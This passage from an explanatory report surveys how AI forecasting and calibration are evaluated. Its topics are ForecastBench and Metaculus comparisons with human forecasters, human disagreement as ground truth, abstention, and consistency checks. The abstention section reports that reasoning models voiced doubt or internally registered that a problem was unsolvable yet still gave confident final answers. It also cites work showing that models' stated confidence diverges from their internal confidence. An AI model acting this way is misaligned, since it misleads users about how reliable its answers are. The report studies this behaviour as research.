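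The human forecasts in this comparison come from a single round in July 2024 with 39 superforecasters, and the AI systems have answered different, later questions. ForecastBench therefore compares the two indirectly, by measuring each forecaster against the market on the same questions. This works less well if markets have become easier or harder to beat since 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

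The index also shifts. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system at 75.8. By August the superforecasters had dropped to 75.6 with the same forecasts, because harder questions had entered the pool, which lowers everyone's index.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the claim that AI has matched superforecasters. It objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. This is a fair objection to saying that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, though Good Judgment has an obvious interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

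Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems just copy market prices. ForecastBench's market questions come with a price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. The superforecasters had this price too, though ForecastBench also runs some of its own models without it. Dominus estimates that submitting that price unchanged would earn an index of 70.9, so Cassi and the superforecasters both improved on it, but most others did not. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

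### Metaculus's professionals and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval provides a more current human baseline, because Metaculus's professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots each season. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of ten bots into another. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the bot team's probability for the actual outcome and the Pro team's. For example, the score is −20 if the bot team gave the actual outcome 49% and the Pro team gave it 60%.

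| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure and its p-value of 0.935 come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval in the table follows from that p-value. The bots are no longer clearly behind, but the Pros could still be ahead by a few points. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that the bots often won by larger margins.

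In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Wilson reports that Pros took six of the top ten places.

In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public that closed in September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang says he built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, including Mantic, which finished second.

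A bot's ranking in the Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because the human entrants chose to take part and weren't necessarily among the world's best. Points also depended on how long a forecaster stayed close to the right answer, which favours a bot that can follow the news on every question all day.

Luck also matters when hundreds of people and bots compete. Even if 100 entrants were equally skilled, the top score would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The AI company Preseen came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in summer. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose writer works with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results".

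Examples chosen after the event are weaker still, because any company can find a question on which it beat the crowd. According to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic's chief executive said its system gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30%. He won, so Mantic's forecast was better on that question.

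### Bare models and forecasting systems

Nearly all these successes came from systems built around language models, not from a model answering on its own. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring FutureEval bot tournament, runs several kinds of research at once and combines repeated forecasts.

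A bare model gets only the question and has to rely on its training. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models without tools. When they couldn't see the market price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%. When they could see it, the median rose to 68.1, according to Dominus. This is still lower than the index for copying the price.

Metaculus's own bots, which each use one model and a summary of the news, fall in between. One won the bot tournament in early 2025, and another came second in the next one. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten, and only the one using GPT-5.1 reached the top 20. Metaculus similarly concluded from a survey of developers that the system built around the model makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

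Combining more forecasts helps only if the added forecasts are good. In summer 2026, the team of ten leading bots was almost level with the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If so, results from the bare models in most published studies are a poor guide to how current chatbots perform. For example, KalshiBench found that GPT-5.2 was overconfident, but that result covers one model with one set of instructions and doesn't show how well a system that searches and combines many forecasts would do.

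### Subjects, news and useful disagreement

Performance varies a great deal by subject. Karkar and Chopra gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 yes-or-no questions, 25 on each of six subjects. The models first answered without any outside information, then with up to ten news extracts from before each question's creation date. Averaging the four models' results gives:

| Subject | Right without news (%) | Right with news (%) |
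|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| All six | 64 | 62 |

The gap between geopolitics and finance is probably real, but most of the smaller differences could easily be chance, since a score on 25 questions can easily vary by 10 points through luck. Accuracy on geopolitics may also be high partly because of questions about dramatic events that rarely happen, where "no" is usually right.

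News helped the models on some questions and misled them on others. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but reversed its prediction after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. Another question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but it changed its answer after the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

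The study's accuracy figures are more reliable than its calibration figures. If a model gets 88% of its answers right and always gives its chosen answer at least a 50% chance, its Brier score can't be above 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. GPT-4.1 got 88% right on geopolitics, yet its published score is 0.40. Some of its probabilities must therefore put its chosen answer below 50%, probably because of the same mix-up as in KalshiBench. Luck also inflates the ECE in such small sets. With 25 forecasts in five groups of five, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.17.

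In a larger test, most models also forecast politics better than economics. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and 464 questions from Metaculus. Eleven of the 12 had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. The best model, o3, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics. Experts still beat the models overall.

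A model that forecasts worse than a market can still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined. Suppose half of a set of events have a 70% chance and half have a 50% chance, and the market gives all of them 60%. A model can tell the two kinds apart but exaggerates the difference, giving the first kind 90% and the second 30%. The market's expected Brier score is 0.24 and the model's is worse, at 0.27. But averaging the two forecasts, with twice as much weight on the market's, gives 70% and 50%, for an expected score of 0.23.

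Tiwari and colleagues found this pattern on their 4,974 questions with four bare open models, two gpt-oss and two Llama. They compared the models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Still, combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.4% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models contributed more where a market or crowd had few participants, perhaps because small groups miss more information.

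### Calibration behind the overall scores

A system can match human forecasters' overall score without being well calibrated. Probabilities that are 10 percentage points too high on every question add only 0.01 to a system's Brier score, and the system could offset that by being slightly better at separating events that happen from those that don't. Results on ForecastBench's market questions aren't precise enough to detect a 0.01 difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, so their close scores don't rule out a 10-point error in Cassi's probabilities.

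Few calibration results from 2026 are available for the best forecasting systems. Telling the Future says that AI agents, like human forecasters, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, but this is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement.

Calibration would be especially hard to measure on questions about AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. Because advances in AI tend to happen together, these errors may be one large mistake repeated across many questions.

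### The limit set by chance

Even a forecaster who knew the true chance of every event would expect a Brier score of 0.24 on events with a 60% chance and 0.09 on events with a 90% chance. A score of 0.24 may therefore mean that the forecaster is poor or that nobody could have done better on those questions.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks human forecasters may already be close to the limit of how accurately events can be predicted. In that study, the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sport and 6% smaller for cinema takings. If most of the remaining error is due to chance, the accuracy of AI systems will level off near that of the best humans.

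Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Even a game between the best and worst teams might be only 90–10, while an easy question about geopolitics can be 99–1. Markets in the sports study beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's Pros beat one by about 0.13. The post's author, Scott Alexander, gives about 70–30 odds that AI will far surpass top human forecasters.

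Nobody can measure the limit directly, because each event happens only once and its true probability is never observed. But if a new method reliably reduces the error, the part it removes wasn't due to chance. Tiwari and colleagues got a 3.4% improvement from weak models, so the markets, crowds and statistical methods they used hadn't reached the limit.

The unpredictability of events can explain a high Brier score or a low AUROC, but not persistent overconfidence. If a system gives a 90% probability to hundreds of unrelated events and only 70% of them happen, its probabilities are too high, however hard the events were to predict.

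## Subjective questions and ambiguous images

A tester can't find out whether a joke is funny by waiting, as they could with a future event. Suppose they ask a large group of people, and 60% answer "yes" while 40% answer "no". Researchers have often treated the majority's answer in such cases as the truth.

Scoring answers against the majority view can make a calibration test favour the worse model. When 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% answer "no", one model might match that split while another gives "yes" 100%. Both choose "yes", so the tester marks both right. Over many questions with the same split, the first model has 60% confidence and 100% accuracy, so it looks underconfident by 40 percentage points. The second looks perfectly calibrated, although it gives no probability to the answer that 40% of people chose. The Brier score, where lower is better, also favours the second model,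 which scores 0 while the first scores 0.16.

### The majority as a false ground truth

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model which predicts exactly how people's answers divide should count as perfectly calibrated. Its top answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is above zero. To remove this error, the model would have to exaggerate how much people agree.

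They demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset of several thousand sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence made the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 chose "correct", 31 "neither" and 34 "incorrect". Many pairs are this divisive because the dataset's creators chose ones on which at most three of five earlier judges had agreed.

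On about 1,500 of the pairs, Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, an older language model, with an imaginary model that always states the judges' actual shares. The imaginary model had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa had a better score of 0.14 despite choosing the majority's answer only 74% of the time. (Since the imaginary model is always "right", its ECE also shows that the most popular answer got 75% of the votes on average.)

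If only a few people vote, the recorded majority may not match the majority of the population. When 60% of a population favours "yes", most members of a panel of five will vote "no" 32% of the time. With 100 people, this happens about 2% of the time.

A tester can avoid majority voting by marking each reply against the answer of one randomly chosen person. If 60% of people give a particular answer, a model that gives it 60% confidence would be right 60% of the time, and one that gives it 100% would be overconfident by 40 points. But this only checks calibration on average. Suppose 90% of people answer "yes" to half of the questions and 50% answer "yes" to the other half. A model that gives "yes" a 70% probability every time would be perfectly calibrated against randomly chosen people, but its estimate of how many people answer "yes" would be off by 20 points on every question.

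### Comparing a model with the human response distribution

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model's probabilities with the human response distribution on each question separately. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c - h_c|$$

Here *q<sub>c</sub>* is the probability the model gives to answer *c*, and *h<sub>c</sub>* is the share of people who chose it. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. For the joke, the model that gives 60% and 40% has a distance of 0, and the model that gives 100% to "yes" has a distance of ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

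The calculation works the same way with more answers. Suppose a model gives "correct" 80%, "neither" 15% and "incorrect" 5% for the woman at the loom. The differences from the judges' shares are 0.45, 0.16 and 0.29, which add up to 0.90. The distance is half of that, 0.45. To match the judges, the model would have to move 45 percentage points from "correct" to the other two answers.

A method that nearly eliminates ECE may hardly bring a model closer to people. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, which made all its probabilities less extreme by dividing its internal scores by the same number:

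| Predictions | Matches the majority (%) | ECE | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| The judges' actual shares | 100 | 0.25 | 0 |

They chose the number using the same questions they used for the test, which favours the method. The scaling improved RoBERTa's worst predictions but worsened some that had closely matched people's answers. These figures come from an old model trained for this one task, so they show how the two measures can disagree but not how well today's chatbots predict divided opinion.

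The distance also depends on how many people answered. On a question with a true 60/40 split, even a prediction of 60% will typically differ from the surveyed share by about 4 points with 100 respondents, 9 with 20 and 17 with five. To find a realistic target, Baan and colleagues drew random samples of 20 from the 100 votes and measured how far each sample's shares were from the full results. Large errors were far more common in RoBERTa's predictions than in these samples.

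Like SocietyBench's main calibration score, the distance rewards exaggeration when each question has only one respondent. A tester with few respondents per question should use squared differences instead, as the Brier score does.

### What the tester is asking for

If a chatbot replies "funny, 90%" to the question about the joke, the 90% could be the share of people who would laugh or the chance that most people would. It could also be how strongly the chatbot favours one answer. The tester has to decide which of these to ask for:

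| Question to the model | Good reply if 60% of people say "yes" | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| What share of people will say "yes"? | 60% | Compare with a survey |
| How likely is it that most people will say "yes"? | Close to 100%, if the model knows the split | Compare with the majority in a large survey |
| Do you find it funny? | "Yes" or "no" | No right answer, but the tester can check consistency |
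| Does this have a single right answer? | "No" | Check against questions that do have one |

The second row shows that the majority answer is a valid ground truth when a model predicts what the majority will say. A well-informed model should be almost certain which side is larger even when the split is 60/40. The error Baan and colleagues describe comes from treating a predicted share as confidence in the majority's answer.

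A tester can also measure ordinary calibration by asking what share of people gave a particular answer in a survey, since that share is a fact. The model could give a range that it is 80% sure contains the share. Over many survey questions, about 80% of a well-calibrated model's ranges should contain the actual share. If the surveys are new, the model can't have memorised the results.

A model's own judgement is harder to test. A chatbot can prefer a different poem from most readers without being wrong, but if it states 95% confidence in its choice and then picks the other poem when the tester swaps their order, the 95% did not describe a stable preference. Some methods score such judgements by comparing respondents' reports with one another.

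### Declining to answer

AbstentionBench tests the last kind of reply in the table, in which a model rightly gives no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as subjective if the right answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience. A reply counts as abstaining if it refuses outright, expresses uncertainty or adds caveats.

Even Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall, abstained inconsistently on subjective questions and often gave a definite answer. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones across the whole benchmark.

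Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained less on every dataset, by 24% on average. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch on unsolvable problems. The models' internal states reflected whether a problem had a solution, but the models failed to decline to answer.

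The likely cause is the reward for right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of the model Tülu 3 from several stages of its training. Abstention on most kinds of question improved while the model learned from example replies and human preferences, then fell when developers rewarded it for correct answers that software could check. This reward never favours the reply "people disagree about this", because every question in that kind of training has a right answer.

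Instructions that describe when not to answer are an easy way to reduce part of the problem. They made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without causing many more needless refusals. The results depend on an automated judge, which agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

Abstention is a crude measure for subjective questions because it doesn't account for how opinions are split. Whether fresh bread is nicer than stale bread is a matter of taste, but nearly everyone prefers fresh bread, and a chatbot that declined to answer would be unhelpful.

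### Uncertainty methods when several answers are right

Some methods estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. This works on trivia, where varied answers usually mean the model doesn't know. But if a question has several right answers, a knowledgeable model should vary its answers too.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on such questions in *The Illusion of Certainty*. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. The researchers estimated how likely each answer should be by counting how often Wikipedia supports it. Heat had 31 mentions, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, which gives target probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%.

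They measured a model's real error on each question by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares its answer probabilities *q<sub>c</sub>* with the targets *t<sub>c</sub>*:

$$\text{error} = \sum_c t_c \ln\frac{t_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose a model divides its answers 60/40 between A and B. If the target split is also 60/40, its error is 0. If B is the only right answer, its error is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so a method that measures only how much they vary can't distinguish knowledge of a real split from ignorance of the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of possible answers.

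Their experiments used a base version and a chat version of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each method was scored by how well its uncertainty estimates ranked questions by real error, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. The table averages the published results:

| Method | TriviaQA, one answer | 2,553 ambiguous questions | 468 questions with several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
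| Variety of meanings in repeated answers | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Small network that reads the model's internal state | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Every method lost most of its advantage over chance. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods even tended to assign higher uncertainty where the real error was smaller. A model that spreads its answers widely is closer to the target when the target is also widely spread.

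This is some of the best evidence that success on trivia may not carry over to other questions. But the target comes from Wikipedia mentions rather than from asking people. A model that always answers "heat" has a large error by this measure, even though that answer would satisfy a user who asked for one component. Tomov and colleagues got similar targets from other collections of text, so the counts seem fairly stable. They did not test the confidence that models state in words or numbers.

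### Three kinds of ambiguous picture

A picture can be ambiguous because it is badly drawn, supports two readings, or lacks a detail, and each kind of ambiguity needs a different ground truth.

Even a bad drawing has a right answer, which is what the artist meant to draw, as in the sketch study by Cash and colleagues. A survey can show how hard the drawing is to recognize, but if the artist drew a bridge, the right answer is "bridge" even when 70% of people say "cat".

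The duck-rabbit is a drawing whose long shapes can be seen as a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears, so "duck" and "rabbit" are both correct answers. A tester can ask the model which animal people will name first and compare its probabilities with a survey, or ask it whether the picture allows another reading.

A blurred photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, even if some people mistake it for a dog. Suppose 70% of people label it a cat and 30% a dog. A model that recognises blurred images better than people do might give "cat" 95% and be well calibrated. Its distance from the human response distribution would be 0.25, but that gap would reflect the limits of human vision rather than an error by the model. The human response distribution is therefore the right target for predicting what people will see, but not for judging what a photograph shows.

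Collections of ambiguous pictures often contain more than one kind. *AmbiBench*, a dataset for testing models that process both images and text, includes camouflaged objects as well as pictures that can be seen in two ways. Whether a picture contains a camouflaged animal has a definite answer, even if the animal is hard to find.

For years, researchers have collected labels from many people for the same picture. CIFAR-10H, a well-known example released with the 2019 paper *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, contains human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses these photographs to show that people agree almost completely on some pictures and disagree strongly on others, and argues that reducing their labels to one majority answer teaches models false confidence. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*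 (2026) discusses research that uses samples of people to decide how much a model's interpretations should vary.

### Ducks, rabbits and forced choices

Models usually name only one reading of a picture that can be seen in two ways. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the LLaVA family on the duck-rabbit. Because the models' training data may include text about such a famous picture, they also generated 50 new ones that look like a different animal when turned by 90 degrees. For each model, they kept between 37 and 44 of these, depending on whether the model's preferred reading changed as the picture turned.

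When asked to list every animal in an ambiguous picture, one representative model assigned only about 10% probability to replies naming more than one animal, even at the angle where the two readings were most evenly matched. It assigned such replies at least 98% when a picture showed a duck beside a rabbit, so it could list two animals when there were two. All five models also usually answered "1" when asked how many objects an ambiguous picture contained.

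People also see one reading at a time, and "duck" is a valid answer, so this behaviour isn't necessarily a calibration failure. A model would be miscalibrated if it said it was nearly certain that the picture can't show a rabbit, but this experiment didn't test that.

Small changes to the picture or the question strongly affected the models' choices. Turning the duck-rabbit slightly made "rabbit" the more likely answer, and adding "It's Easter" to the request also favoured the rabbit. But such hints had almost no effect on pictures that showed only the other animal. Because token probabilities for an ambiguous picture depend partly on the angle and the wording, a tester who compares them with people's answers has to show people the same picture and ask the same question.

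The answer options given to a model can hide whether it has noticed an ambiguity. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) collected 40 descriptions from LLaVA-1.6-7B for each of 83 pictures that can be seen in two ways. The model clearly favoured one reading for 38 pictures. For ten others, at least 95% of the descriptions gave neither reading, for example by calling a picture of a young or old woman a line drawing of a person. When Agate asked the model to choose between the two readings, it chose one for all ten pictures, and for seven of them it gave the same answer at least 70% of the time.

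A tester who offered only the two readings of each picture would have concluded that the model had a clear preference on those seven pictures. Adding "both" and "can't tell" as options would let the model express the ambiguity.

Agate also looked inside the model for visual features associated with each reading. On 50 of the 69 pictures suitable for this analysis, features for both readings were active at once. These 50 included all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit, although about 92% of the model's descriptions of that image named a duck. The image-processing part of the model had apparently detected the rabbit, but the descriptions left it out. This result comes from one small model and one way of finding features.

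### Confidence about pictures

A model that gives the same answer about a picture every time can look certain when it should be unsure. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an object that a model called a "pouch" every time, although the dataset's answer was "bag". When they altered the picture slightly, the model's answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

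One study used pictures meant to mislead models and kept only those that a model had got wrong. When the model's internal processing of a picture showed little uncertainty, its repeated answers hardly varied. Altering the pictures made the answers vary more, so the researchers recommend measuring uncertainty by altering the picture and checking how much the answers change. Rewording the question also makes the answers vary more, but the new answers may reflect the wording more than the picture.

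Each picture has one official answer, so the method is better at predicting mistakes than at identifying valid alternative readings. The official answer can also be debatable. A pouch is a kind of small bag, so "pouch" may be a reasonable reply that the dataset counts as an error.

In December 2023, *Confidence is Key*, a bachelor's thesis by Groot, tested the stated confidence of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision on questions about 38 pictures and found both overconfident most of the time. When asked to count pieces of sushi, GPT-4V gave a number with 90% confidence, but the official answer was zero because the sushi wasn't edible. A person who took the question to include models of food would also have been marked wrong. Groot deliberately included trick questions, which tend to make any respondent look overconfident.

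More recent research suggests that a model's stated confidence about pictures can be a poor guide to its other signs of uncertainty. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in two models on degraded pictures, and its title states the conclusion. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to rate its confidence in what it saw and, separately, in its reasoning. When the researchers varied parts of the model's written analysis, the first rating barely changed in roughly two thirds of cases or more. Extra calibration training made this more common.

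Neither of these studies is about two-way pictures, and neither Takatsuki and colleagues nor Agate asked for stated confidence. The LLaVA models are also small and old, so today's leading chatbots may behave differently. To find out, a tester could show a current chatbot newly generated two-way pictures and ask three questions in separate conversations: what it sees, what share of people will name each reading first, and whether the picture has another valid reading. The test should also include pictures with one clear subject, to check whether the model recognises ambiguity or just reports a second reading for every picture.

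If 70 out of 100 people name the duck first and 30 name the rabbit, a model that predicts 95% and 5% has a distance of 0.25 from the human split. The model may still correctly classify both readings as valid, so the test should report that result separately from the distance.

### When disagreement is a mistake

The strongest reason to keep majority answers is that some disagreement is just error. Weaving on a loom isn't sewing, so the 35 people who chose "definitely correct" for the woman at the loom may have read carelessly or confused the two crafts. If so, treating their votes as a legitimate point of view would reward a model for predicting a mistake.

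Other splits are harder to dismiss. In another ChaosNLI pair, a child kicks a football towards the goal, and 100 people judged whether a player was passing the ball. Of these, 36 chose "correct", 33 chose "neither" and 31 chose "incorrect". The description doesn't make clear whether the kick is a shot or a pass. But the rules included "neither" for such cases, so some of the disagreement may be about how to apply the rules.

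The instructions may also have shaped the votes. They told judges to pick the best category when unsure, so a vote doesn't show whether the judge had doubts. An even split could therefore mean that people firmly disagree or that most of them are guessing. The instructions also warned that judges with low estimated accuracy might be disqualified, which gave them a reason to choose the answer they thought others expected.

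Careless answers distort survey results most on questions where people otherwise agree. Suppose everyone who reads a question would answer "yes", but 10% of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random. The survey will show 95% and 5%, so a model that correctly gives "yes" 100% will seem to be 5 points off. If the real split is 60/40, the same random clicking changes it only to 59/41.

A tester can look for errors by asking some people the same question again a few weeks later. Random answers should change more often than settled opinions. Repeating the question won't catch someone who consistently confuses weaving with sewing, so the tester can also show people the reasons others gave and let them revise their answers. If most of the 35 changed their vote after reading how a loom works, their original answers were probably mistakes. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult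 to separate real disagreement from noise.

### Whose answers count

Even without errors, a survey describes only the people who took part. Suppose 90% of younger people and 30% of older people find the joke funny. The survey result will be 60% if the two groups are equal in number, 78% if four in five respondents are younger, and 42% if one in five is. The majority answer can therefore change from "yes" to "no" with the mix of ages, even if nobody changes their mind.

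A model that predicts 60% would have a distance of 0 in the first survey and 0.18 in each of the others. The tester therefore has to choose the population before seeing the model's replies and name it in the question, for example "What share of adults in Britain would find this funny?" Paid online data labellers are a convenient sample, but they may not resemble the chatbot's users.

Baan and colleagues also warn that an overall distribution may hide groups with different views. If a survey has equal numbers of young and old respondents, and 90% of one group but only 30% of the other answer yes, a prediction of 60% matches the whole sample but is 30 points off for each group. If the survey is large enough, the tester can ask for a separate prediction for each group and score them separately.

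## Questions that will not be settled in time

The number of people pandemics will kill over the next century won't be known in time to score anyone's forecast, and a survey can't establish it the way it can establish what people think. Counterfactual questions are never settled. A conditional question, such as whether the stock market will crash if the Democrats win the next election, is settled only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a tester who needs 190 settled questions has to ask roughly 1,900.

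### Forecasts that contradict each other

If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and we can tell without waiting for the outcome. Someone who believed both would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever happens.

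Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test on this idea. It has ten checks, each based on a rule that probabilities must obey. These are the main ones, with invented examples:

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 60% and 50% |
| Rewording | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 60%, then 45% |
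| Consequence | If A implies B, A can't be more likely than B | Winning by at least 5 points: 40%; by at least 1 point: 35% |
| Both | "A and B" can't be more likely than A or than B | A: 30%; A and B: 35% |
| Condition | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 50%, 40%, and 30% for both instead of 20% |

The researchers measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the measure is

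$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

If two forecasts should add up to 100% but are 60% and 50%, they score about 0.01, the threshold chosen for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, with a total of 90%, but they score 0.057. A ten-point difference matters more at the ends of the scale, where it can separate a rare event from an almost impossible one.

Language models often failed these checks. Paleka and colleagues gave eight models from 2024 questions taken from forecasting sites or written from news articles, asking each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the opposites check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from the news.

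Forecasting agents still give conflicting probabilities when they answer related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a news search and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions along with related ones. Its probabilities for a question and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but their sum had a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to missing 100% by about 22 percentage points. According to *Telling the Future*, forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, which may be true within one conversation.

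### How far consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues also knew the outcomes of their questions, so they could check whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' contradictions and their Brier scores. A positive number means fewer contradictions went with better forecasts.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
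|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Condition, with a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The condition check predicted accuracy well on both sets, while the opposites check correlated with it in the wrong direction on one. The overall correlations partly reflect the fact that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general exam for language models, also predicted forecasting accuracy, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks together therefore added only a little to what a tester could learn from an ordinary exam. Even the best correlation only helps to rank forecasters, and can't show whether a particular forecast is right.

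A forecaster can also be consistent and useless. One who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite passes seven of the ten checks, including the opposites check, but gives no information about what will happen. This forecaster fails the condition check, because 50% × 50% is 25% and the forecaster gives 50% for both events together. But a forecaster who treated every event as a separate coin toss, and gave 25% for any two together, could pass all ten checks. So could one who gave 90% to events that never happen and 10% to their opposites.

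Removing contradictions doesn't reliably improve forecasts either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Yuan and colleagues compared two methods that removed every contradiction they measured between forecasts. Moving each group of forecasts to a nearby consistent set improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 2.8%, while having a language model reconcile them without special training made the score 4.0% worse. Their own method, a small model trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%. Most of that gain depended on the reasoning, without which the improvement was only 2.7%. The training also used the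 outcomes of settled questions, which aren't available for forecasts about 2100.

Consistency checks are still useful for distant questions because they can be run today, and a model that fails many of them has a problem with its forecasts however the events turn out. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

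Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers with each other. Another approach compares them with other people's answers. This takes some care, because if a survey paid people for agreeing with the majority, anyone who expected to be in the minority would have a reason to lie.

Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will choose each option. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer *k* as

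$$\text{score}_k = \ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

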